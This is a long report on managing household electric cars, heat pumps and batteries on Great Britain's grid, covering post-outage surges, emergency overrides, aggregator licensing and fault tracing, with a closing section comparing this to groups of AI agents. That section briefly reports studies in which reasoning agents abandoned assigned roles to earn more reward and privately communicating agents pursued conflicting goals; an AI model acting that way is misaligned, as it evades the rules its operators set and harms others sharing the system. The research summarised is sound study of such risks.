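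On a street of a hundred homes with thirty electric cars that each use 7 kWh a day, each car would need 14 kWh after two days without power. If they all started charging at 7 kW, they would draw 210 kW for two hours. That is more than the 200 kW engineers planned for the whole street, and the heating would be starting at the same time. At the charging standard's minimum of about 1.4 kW, the same cars would draw 42 kW and finish in ten hours.

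The network operator may be unable to send that lower limit because the communication equipment has also lost power. Sygensys tested one combination of car, charger and broadband equipment and found that communication took nearly three minutes to recover. The charger also needed a manual reset after an interruption of a tenth of a second. Other equipment may behave very differently. Owners who have been cold for two days are also likely to use any override they have.

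These problems matter most when operators have to restart the grid. They start a generator with no load and then reconnect demand in blocks, keeping voltage and frequency within range after each one, so they need to know roughly how much power each block will draw. Chargers that start immediately make a block larger than expected, while chargers that wait for instructions make it look small at first and then grow a few minutes later, after the operator has moved on to the next one.

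The British government proposes that company-controlled appliances wait for new schedules after a power cut. This avoids an immediate surge, but the aggregator must then release its cars gradually to prevent a second one. The rule also needs a time limit in case the aggregator never reconnects. After a long outage, a charger should start at minimum power after a random delay and stay there until it receives a limit or several hours have passed. The owner's override could then give a car more power only where the street's supply had spare capacity.

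Cars could also help, since Sygensys expects many future models to be able to supply a house or the grid. But if discharging cars all respond to low frequency during a restart, a block may export power when the operator expected it to draw power. Operators should therefore leave that response off until they have tested it.

### Emergency override

NESO's second study also recommended regulations that allow emergency control of household devices. Australia already has such regulations, though mainly for rooftop solar. On mild sunny days, South Australia's rooftop panels can displace the controllable generation that the system operator needs to keep the grid stable. Since September 2020, owners of new solar systems in the state have had to name a registered agent, a company that can switch the panels off remotely in an emergency. The system operator first used this power in March 2021. Victoria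 has required a similar emergency backstop for new home solar systems since October 2024.

The power to order cuts in solar output is useful only if enough devices obey. SA Power Networks reports 90 per cent compliance, but that figure mostly reflects paperwork and installation tests, so the share that would respond to a real order is probably lower. Suppose panels in a state are producing 2 GW, half of that comes from panels new enough to fall under the rule, and the operator needs to remove 500 MW. If 90 per cent obey, it can remove 900 MW. If 40 per cent obey, it can remove only 400 MW and has to find the other 100 MW some other way. An operator should measure the share that responds by ordering a brief cut on an ordinary day and checking meter readings from a sample of homes.

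The main objection to a central override is that one fault, or one attacker, could switch off everything it controls. Sygensys quotes the trade association Energy UK, which similarly argued in 2021 against sending all smart charging through the national smart meter network, to avoid single points of failure. The objection holds even for an override that can only reduce power. A false order that stopped 2 GW of charging would push frequency up, and a false order cutting South Australia's solar output would remove supply the state was using.

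If one central system controls every device and works 95 per cent of the time, the operator can reach all the devices on most days and none on the others. If control is divided among ten separate agents, each equally reliable, the operator can still reach 95 per cent of devices on average, and a total failure is very unlikely unless the agents share a cloud service or software supplier. However, the operator has to send ten orders and check that ten companies have carried them out.

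The safest design limits what any single order can do. Operators could divide the devices into groups small enough that a false order to any one group would change power by less than the 1.8 GW that NESO's reserves can cover, and require separate approval for orders to each group. Devices should change power over several minutes and return to normal when the order expires. They should also keep responding automatically to grid frequency, which needs no central system, because an override that takes minutes is too slow to stop a sudden fall in frequency.

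## Licensing aggregators and tracing faults

A power station must accept the grid's technical rules before it can connect. An aggregator connects no equipment of its own, so it can control hundreds of megawatts of other people's devices without accepting most of those rules. Great Britain plans to close this gap by requiring a licence. Once the requirement takes effect, a company that remotely controls household devices without a licence or an exemption will commit an offence.

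### Who needs a licence

The licence covers load controllers, which send the signals that change a device's power, and flexibility service providers, which hold the contracts with households. Many aggregators will be both. The devices in scope are private cars and their chargers, most electric heating, and home batteries.

DESNZ sorts messages sent to a device into three types. An instruction sets when the device runs and at what power. A constraint sets a limit, such as no more than 5 kW between 5 and 7 pm. An incentive, such as a list of prices, lets the device set its own schedule. Only companies that create instructions or constraints, or change their effect, count as load controllers.

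| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An aggregator tells a charger to start at 1 am | Yes |
| An aggregator limits a charger to 5 kW in the early evening | Yes |
| A company in between changes the times or power levels in an instruction | Yes |
| A company passes on an instruction without changing its effect | No |
| A supplier publishes its prices and the charger makes its own schedule | No |
| A manufacturer's cloud service schedules a charger around the customer's tariff and sells nothing to operators or traders | No, under a proposed exemption |

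Companies do not need a load control licence to publish a price, so the new regime does not cover one known cause of herding. If a supplier's cheap period starts thousands of timers at once, only its ordinary supply licence applies.

### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | Ministers put the regulations before Parliament |
| 1 March 2027 | Companies can start applying |
| End of May 2027 | Last date to apply and be sure of an answer in time |
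| March 2028 | Operating without a licence becomes an offence |
| September 2029 | Smaller load controllers licensed at the start have to meet the cyber security standard |

The May date follows from a rule in Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026). Ofgem has nine months to decide each application, and a company that has heard nothing by then receives its licence automatically. This protects existing fleets from a forced shutdown, but a company could get a licence without anyone having assessed its application.

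Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations. As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that ministers had laid them before Parliament. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, written after a related consultation closed on 7 September, still describes the legislation as proposed. The UK government's consultation draft, *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026), refers in its heading to regulations "laid before Parliament", but that is standard wording for such drafts. The government's legislation website publishes draft regulations once ministers have laid them.

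### Joining the codes

The Grid Code sets technical rules for users of the national electricity network, and the Distribution Code does the same for local networks. A load controller will have to comply with the relevant parts of both by joining the Connection and Use of System Code and the Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement. It will also have to join the Balancing and Settlement Code, which Elexon administers.

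These codes were not written with load controllers in mind. DESNZ will require companies to join them but doesn't intend to set any stability requirements itself, because it thinks the code bodies are better placed to decide what should apply. Of the 23 organisations that responded to this proposal, 17 agreed, four disagreed and two were neutral. The objectors cited the burden of joining several codes and the uncertainty of signing up before the duties have been drafted.

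Leaving the details to engineers makes sense because NESO and the network operators know what their systems can bear and can propose a code change without waiting for new legislation. But DESNZ has given no date for the new duties, so a company could hold a licence in March 2028 that doesn't limit how many devices it switches in the same second.

A useful early rule would cap the change in power that one company may plan within any ten seconds. If NESO wanted twenty aggregators together to stay within the 1.8 GW loss it plans for, each could have 90 MW. NESO would have to recalculate the shares as companies joined, and it would face the same arguments over them that a network operator faces when dividing capacity on a street.

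The load control check is the closest thing to a stability duty in the licence itself. Companies have to consider how their instructions could affect devices and the wider grid, using data they have validated. DESNZ says this covers foreseeable risks and reasonable steps, and not matters outside a company's control. An aggregator can check that moving its own 200 MW is harmless, but it can't foresee that nine competitors will each move 200 MW in the same minute, because it can't see their plans. Six of the 25 respondents opposed the wording of the check, and one complaint was that responsibility would be hard to assign when other companies or customers had influenced the result.

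Ofgem will concentrate its early compliance work on cyber security, fair treatment of customers, and companies' operational, financial and managerial controls. Grid stability is not included, although Ofgem names it as one of the three risks the wider programme is meant to address. Leaving it out makes sense while there are no stability duties to enforce, but Ofgem should add it once the code bodies write them.

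### Cyber security above and below 300 MW

The cyber security rules depend on how much load a company controls. DESNZ expects to designate companies that control at least 300 MW, equivalent to about 43,000 home chargers at full power, as operators of essential services. These companies would then have to meet the existing security regulations for critical infrastructure and a stricter set of standards.

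The licence sets lighter standards for smaller companies. They have 18 months to comply and must pay an independent reviewer to assess them every year. Ofgem has dropped its plan for routine inspections of these companies, partly because many run on cloud services, which leave little to see on a site visit.

The 300 MW threshold is reasonable for protecting against an attack on one company, since it is a sixth of the loss that NESO plans for. Several respondents told Ofgem that capacity alone is a poor guide to risk, and that weaknesses can arise where different companies' systems interact. Ofgem noted the concern and replied that its job was to implement the government's policy.

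Suppose seven aggregators each control 290 MW, just over 2 GW in total. If one software platform creates the instructions for all of them, the platform is probably also a load controller, subject to the stricter rules. But if each company runs its own copy of the same program, or they all rent the same cloud service, none of them crosses the threshold for those rules, and one flaw could still affect the whole 2 GW.

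### Could a herding fleet be exempt?

DESNZ proposes to exempt companies from licensing if their control of devices benefits only the customer. A company would need a licence if it trades in the wholesale market or sells services to NESO or a network operator, even if nobody can show that this involves its customers' devices. It would also need one if it had a contract that let a trader use those devices. A manufacturer that only charges its customers' batteries in cheap hours would be exempt.

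A herding fleet could therefore fall under the exemption, which has no size limit. Suppose one manufacturer's cloud service starts charging all its customers' home batteries at 00:30, when a popular tariff becomes cheaper. With 360,000 batteries charging at 5 kW each, demand would jump by 1.8 GW. Probably no manufacturer has a fleet near that size in Great Britain yet. The 76,000 recently installed batteries counted earlier would add only 380 MW, even if they all came from one brand.

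DESNZ argues that oversight matters less when an activity doesn't directly serve the electricity system. But grid frequency depends on the size and speed of a change in demand, whoever benefits from it.

The exemption could also leave a gap when combined with the draft appliance rules. Those rules excuse some devices from the randomised delay, and DESNZ is relying on licence conditions to cover them instead. An exempt manufacturer has no licence, so on a plain reading its devices could be subject to neither the delay nor the licence conditions.

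There is a case for some exemption, because without one the licence would cover ordinary product features, such as scheduling a heat pump from the manufacturer's server. Some respondents warned that manufacturers would remove smart functions to avoid the regulation. DESNZ could meet both concerns by making the exemption conditional on random start times. It has the legal power to attach conditions but doesn't think this exemption needs any.

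DESNZ is also considering exempting small fleets from the licence, with a threshold of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW based on the devices' rated power. Its analysis suggests the licence could cost some small companies more than 10 per cent of their revenue. It expects an incident at one such company to be local and brief.

That is plausible for one company acting alone. But 52 companies with 35 MW each would control 1.8 GW, and if they all followed the same price, frequency would fall as fast as if one company controlled the whole amount. Much smaller fleets can put local networks at risk. DESNZ equates 1 MW with about 130 chargers, enough to use up the planned capacity of four typical streets. It considered withholding the exemption from fleets clustered in one area, but decided this was too complex for the first phase. The consultation closed on 7 September 2026, and the final order is due in 2027,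 so the terms could still change.

### Other routes into the rules

In March 2025 ACER sent the European Commission a draft network code on demand response. It would set common EU rules for how aggregators qualify to sell services, how operators measure what aggregators deliver, and how system and network operators coordinate. The code is not binding until the Commission adopts it.

The Australian Energy Market Commission made a rule in December 2024 that lets aggregators choose, from May 2027, to bid their fleets into the system operator's dispatch process and follow the resulting targets, as power stations do. The operator will then know what those fleets will do, but it will still have to guess what the rest will do.

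In the United States, the federal energy regulator's Order 2222 of 2020 requires regional market operators to accept fleets as small as 100 kW. Aggregators must meet the market's metering and data rules to sell. The regions are phasing in the order at different speeds, and some did not plan to finish before 2028. The order does not cover the separate grid that serves most of Texas, where the operator has run its own pilot.

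These routes mainly bind aggregators that choose to sell something to an operator. The British licence also covers aggregators that only trade in the wholesale market. Manufacturers that follow retail tariffs on their customers' behalf are largely outside all of these routes.

### Seeing a fleet

To foresee trouble, an operator has to know how many devices there are, where they are, and whose software controls them. According to the UK government, British network operators estimate that they have records of fewer than half the small devices on their networks. The government blames unclear duties to register, inconsistent data standards and paperwork. The operators also have restricted access to data on how the devices run.

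The UK government asked for solutions in July 2025 and summarised the 43 responses in *Improving the visibility of distributed energy assets*. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), a set of factsheets from 4 November, includes one titled "Asset visibility installer obligation", which suggests from its title that ministers want to make installers register what they fit. That would help more with new devices than with those already in homes.

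Under the licence, Ofgem will ask load controllers once a year for their capacity and the types and numbers of their devices. Fleets are growing so quickly that these figures could be well out of date before the next update. Ofgem doesn't plan to ask where the devices are or which companies share a software platform.

Once something has gone wrong, investigators need measurements, and the right interval depends on what they are looking for.

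| Interval | Readings per device per day | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | Whether a fleet moved to a different half-hour | Whether devices started together |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | Ramps, and how widely starts are spread | Steps and fast oscillations |
| 1 second | 86,400 | Steps, ramps and most oscillations | Why the devices moved |

Half-hourly readings are still useful. A charger that starts exactly at 00:30 uses 3.5 kWh in that half-hour, while chargers that spread their starts evenly over the first ten minutes average 2.9 kWh. Data from enough homes could therefore reveal a charger model that ignores the randomised delay, but it couldn't distinguish a properly spread fleet from one that all started at 00:35, because both would average 2.9 kWh.

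One-minute readings would be enough to tell those two cases apart, but they could hide an oscillation. The 57,000 chargers in the earlier example would appear to draw a steady 200 MW.

Second-by-second readings from all 1.8 million battery cars in the United Kingdom would produce about 156 billion values a day. Giving every car an accurate meter and a reliable connection would probably cost more than handling that data. OVO's cars provided about 0.25 kW each when NESO asked for more demand, so if the equipment cost £50 per car (an invented figure), it would cost £200 for every kilowatt of response. A 50 MW grid battery needs only one metering point.

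Sampling a fleet is cheaper than monitoring every car. If 15 per cent of a 500,000-car fleet is charging, second-by-second readings from 1,000 randomly chosen cars would put the total load at 525 MW, give or take about 77 MW. Someone other than the aggregator should choose the sample, because the aggregator could pick the chargers that perform best.

Another option is for each device to record only its changes in power, with the time and the reason. If every charger changed power twenty times a day, the country's cars would produce 36 million records a day, over 4,000 times fewer than second-by-second readings would. The devices would need accurate clocks, since an investigator has to know which ones changed power first.

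### Causes that get lost between companies

A command to start charging may pass from an aggregator to a software platform and then to the charger manufacturer's server before it reaches the charger. Each company may keep its own log, with its own clock and its own reference number for the same device. An investigator has to match these records before asking why the command was sent.

Some of the evidence also disappears. Forecasts refresh every night and companies update their programs, so the software may behave differently by the time anyone investigates. Replaying one company's program can also miss the fault. In the earlier price-feedback example, the swings grew only when all three aggregators responded together. To reproduce an event like that, an investigator would need every company's program and data from that night, which competitors have reasons not to share.

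The British licence only partly provides for a full investigation of a fault. Ofgem will be able to demand information from licensed companies, but DESNZ did not include a duty to keep data, so a company may have deleted the relevant logs. Exempt manufacturers won't have to provide anything under the licence.

Two low-cost changes would help trace faults. Ofgem could require load controllers to keep their logs for, say, 90 days. Every instruction could also carry a reference number that each company passes on unchanged. DESNZ could include this number in the common specification it is already developing for messages to smart devices.

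A good incident report would let an outsider repeat the investigators' calculation. It should contain:

- frequency or voltage during the event, the size of the change this implies, and the inertia assumed
- the number of devices that changed power in each company's fleet, and their power before and after
- what triggered them, such as a command, a price, a timer or a lost connection
- software updates in the preceding days, and any platform or cloud service that the companies share
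- how much of the change remains unexplained.

### Auditing one imagined event

Suppose that at 00:30 on a January night in 2029, frequency starts to fall at 0.12 Hz per second and reserves stop it at 49.8 Hz. The grid has 102 GVA.s of stored energy, so by the earlier formula the step in power was 0.12 × 2 × 102 / 50, or about 490 MW. NESO's metering shows that a grid battery stopped discharging at that moment, which accounts for 60 MW. To trace the rest, the investigators ask the companies running the largest fleets for their records.

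| Source | Evidence | Change in the first two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid battery at the end of its contract | NESO's metering | 60 MW |
| Aggregator A, 40,000 cars | Command log shows starts spread over ten minutes | 1 MW |
| Aggregator B, 45,000 cars | In a random sample, 94 per cent of chargers started at once | 296 MW |
| Manufacturer C, 30,000 home batteries at 3.6 kW | Records that the company shared voluntarily | 108 MW |
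| Unexplained | | 25 MW |

An error in the inertia estimate could easily account for the unexplained 25 MW, which is about 5 per cent of the total. C is exempt from the licence and could have refused to help. That would have left 133 MW, more than a quarter of the step, unexplained, and the investigators could not have told home batteries from car timers.

They still have to find out why B's cars started together. B's engineers show that their program gave every car the same start time and relied on the charger to add a random delay. The charger manufacturer shows that an update three days earlier disabled the delay whenever a company controlled the charger directly, which the manufacturer believed the rules allowed.

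Neither company's records show a fault. B's program sent the schedule it was designed to send, and the charger did what its new software specified. The cause becomes clear only when somebody compares the two companies' records. The frequency records support this explanation, because they show no such jump on the nights before the update.

B can fix the problem and test the diagnosis by giving each car its own start time. If the diagnosis is right and nothing else changes, the next night's step should shrink to about 194 MW, and frequency should fall at about 0.05 Hz per second. If frequency still falls at 0.12 Hz per second, something other than B's fleet caused most of the jump.

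## What the grid case shows about other systems of separately controlled AI agents

In the imagined event of January 2029, two companies' software worked as designed, but the interaction between them still caused a fault. Other AI agents now work in a similar arrangement, where each one trades, plans routes or submits computing jobs for its own user but shares a market, road or server with the others. Most of the evidence about how such groups behave comes from experiments with agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

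### Good service to each user

The three aggregators in the price-feedback example were each stable alone but unstable together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally proves that the same can happen with software agents. An agent counts as safe in isolation if, working alone, it never runs a dangerous program, whatever input it receives. The proof describes two agents that meet this standard but form an unsafe system when they can send each other numbers. Testing agents one at a time therefore can't certify that a system of them is safe, though the proof doesn't show how common such pairs are.

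*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a milder failure. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, using two simulated servers. After recovering from a breakdown, server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In one test, nine jobs were left with one round to go, and every agent saw a record proving that A was working again. Together, the servers could have finished eight of those jobs. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew how A could recover, all nine remaining agents chose A in all 24 repetitions, so six jobs finished and B was unused. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success at A, and any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to B.

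The record cut missed deadlines from about 30 per cent to 19 per cent, but all five models in the study still left some capacity unused after receiving it.

Agents can also ask for too much. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which five agents share a server with 20 units of capacity. If each requests 8 units, the overload leaves each with a return of only 2. Under the example's formula, agents have an incentive to keep their requests high. If the other four request 4 units each, an agent that requests 8 gets a return of about 5.6 instead of 4. If the other four request 8 each, an agent that cuts its request to 4 gets 1.2 instead of 2.

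One possible objection is that the individual agents were flawed to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies in which well-behaved agents produced bad group results, and acknowledges that none of the studies showed the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. This objection applies less to the server test, because choosing the larger server was reasonable for any single agent.

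### Shared signals and shared models

The closest parallel to herding on the grid is a road experiment by the same team. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it. The average trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, and 60.8 if each one tosses a coin.

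| Daily message to every agent | Average travel time | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all agents change roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Uneven, with much switching |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Close to balance |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96 per cent stay on one road |

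With the warning, the agents expected the quieter road to fill up and avoided it, so it stayed nearly empty. On a day when 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut that to 26.4 if it alone had switched. The agents hardly ever switched, even when the runs were extended to 100 days.

People did better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some consistently took the recommended road and others avoided it, which is the kind of diversity that keeps a street's electricity demand low. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so anyone who had let an agent choose would have been worse off.

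The size of the effect varies by model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, crowded onto one road at its default settings even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

Copies of one model have trouble giving different answers, even when that is their only goal. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs for answering open questions differently, such as when asked to name a city. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies.

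Using several suppliers may add less diversity than it appears to, however. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If those leftovers have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average of *N* models has variance

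(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Averaging eight models therefore gives about 0.011, compared with 0.003 for eight independent models. More capable models were more alike, but models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from rival companies.

Similarity among agents is not always harmful. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices tracked true value better as language-model traders replaced random ones. But when all the traders read the same false commentary, which claimed that the value shown to them was 25 to 30 per cent too high, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone. In the server test, the shared evidence was true but still caused crowding, because there wasn't room for every agent that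 acted on it.

Diversity among agents can also make overload worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that mixing models did this when capacity was scarce, and that overload fell to almost nothing when capacity was plentiful.

There is much less evidence from real markets. Ballestero and colleagues cite a field study of cryptocurrency trading in which access to generative AI made decisions more uniform. By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, includes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did. None of the studies in that survey reports coordination between firms in a live market.

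### Limits built into each agent

Random delays work for software as they do for chargers. Anthropic builds them into Claude Code, its programming agent, which can run scheduled tasks. Without a delay, many users' tasks would contact the company's servers at the same moment. A recurring task starts late by up to half the gap between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes. One-off tasks set for the hour or half-hour start up to 90 seconds early. Tasks that repeat every five minutes are exempt, because the service stores text from the previous run for only five minutes and a late start would lose it. British car chargers also have an exemption for cases where a delay would spoil the service.

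A poorly designed source of randomness can synchronise agents that are supposed to act independently. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari asked groups of four agents, which could not communicate, to keep participation close to a third. Groups of GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent random choice when each agent had its own random identification number.

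When all four agents in a group had the same identifier, 91 per cent of the Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. The agents appeared to treat the identifier as a random draw and participate if it fell in the lowest third of its range, so agents in the same group usually made the same choice. Their average participation rate stayed near a third, so a check on the average would have missed this.

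Identifiers that began with the time of creation caused a different error. They all fell in the lowest third, so more than nine in ten agents participated. Charger software that generates its delay from the time of day would fail in a similar way, and Germany's 50.2 Hz rule for solar panels also gave separate owners a common trigger. Telling the agents to choose independently only reduced the problem. Giving each agent a private random number eliminated it, and in all 768 answers the agent participated exactly when its number was below a third.

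The right amount of randomness also depends on how many agents use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and the smaller side won. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small advantage. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six they did worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

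Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Stronger agents detect the lean and choose the other side with probability *q*. If the stronger agents all follow that rule, their advantage disappears once their share of the population reaches

*f*\* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, that is a quarter. Stronger agents can keep an advantage beyond this point if each sometimes replaces its choice with a coin toss. In this example, they must do this more than 22 per cent of the time when they make up 30 per cent of the population, and more than 67 per cent of the time when they make up half. Similarly, how strongly an aggregator can safely react to prices depends on how many others are reacting.

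The experiment had only 11 agents and one pair of models. It also showed that giving agents private random numbers is not enough, because the Pro agents mostly ignored them and did not regain their advantage.

### The selling program of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 a program following a simple rule helped set off a crash across the United States stock market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' account, in which a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 pm. These contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

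A big order should do less damage in a busy market, but the program's own sales helped to create the volume that set its selling pace. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought the first contracts and then resold them. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that this extra volume made the program sell faster. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*, it finished in 20 minutes an order that would normally take several hours.

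In one 14-second stretch, the regulators counted more than 27,000 contracts in trades involving high-frequency firms, which bought only about 200 more than they sold. Nine per cent of 27,000 is about 2,400, so the rule allowed the fund's program to sell that many more contracts in the next minute, although this trading had absorbed almost none of the selling.

The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in it for five seconds, though traders could still change their orders. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

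The pause covered only one exchange. Shares traded elsewhere kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been minutes earlier. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the market regulator then required all US exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Despite this rule, many exchange-traded funds sold in August 2015 at prices far from the value of the shares they held.

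The high-frequency firms' share of the blame is disputed. The early version of the study concluded that they made the crash worse but did not cause it. In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues emphasise that the firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The firms and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. Years later, the futures regulator concluded that a British trader's deceptive orders had also contributed significantly to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. The fund's program is therefore a well-documented cause of the crash, but probably not the only one.

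### What the grid has that most agent systems lack

| Feature | On the grid | In most systems of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A variable everyone can measure | Frequency, available at any socket | A status page or traffic count that may be out of date |
| A known physical limit | A loss of 1.8 GW, or a transformer's rating | Known to a server's owner, but unknown for a market |
| An operator with legal authority | NESO, backed by Ofgem | An exchange or cloud company, each covering only its own service |
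| A narrow set of actions | Draw or supply a few kilowatts | Write messages, spend money, run programs |
| Equipment that can refuse | A charger that protects the fuse whatever it is told | A server can reject a request, but a person who receives a misleading email has no such protection |

In the server experiment, the agents' shared status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed server A as broken after the server had recovered. In a version where no agent had yet succeeded at A, agents with only the basic rules never tried it in 1,152 decisions. In another version, a 69-word description of how A might recover cut GPT-6 Luna's share of missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent. Chargers don't need a similar explanation for grid frequency, because they measure it directly.

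Fresh information can make agents do worse when it describes what other agents just did. Ezaki and colleagues ran a version in which neither server failed and each agent could see the last round's requests. All 16 agents went to server A, the ten that A rejected went to B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. This happened in all twelve groups. The jobs finished sooner when the request counts were hidden. SSEN's workshop participants had warned of the same pattern among aggregators.

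Frequency is also one number that means the same to every device. AI agents usually read a text description instead, and *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that its format matters. Groups of GPT agents synchronised when they read numerical summaries of each other's positions, but never when they read the same information as a histogram. Claude agents did the opposite when the influence between agents was stronger. A message format that does not synchronise one company's agents in testing may therefore synchronise another's.

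### Where AI agents are harder to manage, and where they are easier

A manufacturer might look for a way around the ten-minute delay in its chargers, but language-model agents can look for ways around rules themselves. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, agents with stronger reasoning tended to drop their assigned roles when this earned them more reward. Like rules for aggregators, rules for such agents need testing against participants that are trying to profit from them.

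AI agents can also send each other messages, which competing aggregators currently don't do. This could help, just as drivers who could talk would soon agree to split between the two roads. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work in which private communication led agents to pursue conflicting goals without being told to collude, and made the group perform worse. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests a more formal kind of cooperation, in which agents write and enforce their own rules for a shared resource. It is an early experiment, with groups of five and a single type of resource.

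The hardest difference to handle is that other AI agents can take a wider range of actions. The ranking that settles conflicts between a driver, an aggregator and a network operator works because their instructions all reduce to a range of kilowatts. An agent that books travel may have a user who wants to arrive early, an employer who wants a low fare and an airline website that displays a prompt to buy now. These instructions can't all be expressed in a single unit, and nobody can list every harmful combination of actions in advance.

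On the other hand, mistakes in software are often quick and easy to correct. Correcting one setting on Germany's solar panels required a visit to each site, while a company can change the instructions to all its AI agents in a day. In the road experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful warning with plain travel times after 30 days, and average travel time fell from 92 minutes to between 67 and 74 within a few simulated weeks.

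The change was not smooth, however, because at least 86 per cent of the agents switched roads together on the first day and crowded the other one. Companies should therefore introduce even a good correction in stages, as an aggregator should with a charger update. Warning only some of the agents also worked well. In groups of 20, travel time averaged 71 minutes when all the agents received plain travel times, 65 when five received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did.

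Researchers can also test the real software in advance and rerun the same evening repeatedly, which they can't do with 1.8 million drivers. The main road experiment recorded 118,000 decisions by the same model that a company might use. A test covers only the agents included in it, so rival companies would still have to share theirs or agree on a neutral tester.

### What researchers propose

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite shared goals; conflict, where the failure comes from differing goals; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that harm others. Herding on the grid is mostly miscoordination, since no aggregator wants a blackout. An aggregator that lists cars it no longer controls to win a bigger share of a transformer's capacity is in conflict with its rivals. The paper also names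 seven risk factors, including destabilising dynamics, which fits price swings and the 2010 crash.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that governance has to target the whole system, because some failures cannot be reduced to failures of individual agents. Great Britain's licence for load controllers, by contrast, mostly regulates each company separately.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that very general AI will first appear as a group of cooperating specialised agents. They propose that agents trade with each other in controlled markets, partly or wholly separated from the ordinary economy, with audits, reputations and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) examines how separate such markets can be. A special currency could help contain a crisis, but a completely closed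 market would be useless because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The 2010 crash illustrates the difficulty, since it spread from futures to shares through firms that traded in both.

Reputation and audit depend on identifying agents. If a company can relaunch a badly behaved agent under a new name, the agent's past record is no longer useful, and an investigator can't tell whether ten agents are independent or copies run by one firm. Network operators already have a simpler form of this problem with unregistered devices connected to the grid.

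*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) proposes designing the rules of interaction instead of relying on each model to behave well. Researchers would produce a harmful group pattern in simulation, find which settings are sufficient to cause it, and change those settings. The road experiment shows that this can work, because adding or removing one sentence was enough to change the outcome. The histogram result suggests a limit, since a setting that is dangerous for one model may be safe for another.

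Few people are studying whether individually safe AI systems are safe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked for research that connects the separate fields of AI safety and AI ethics, and found only six papers that address this question.

### The case for relying on prices and liability

A sceptic can argue that most of this machinery is unnecessary. Shared resources usually have an owner who charges for them and turns away excess requests. If too many agents want a cloud company's servers at once, the company can raise the price, and an overload usually just delays a job. A firm whose agent damages somebody else's property can be sued, which gives it a reason to be careful.

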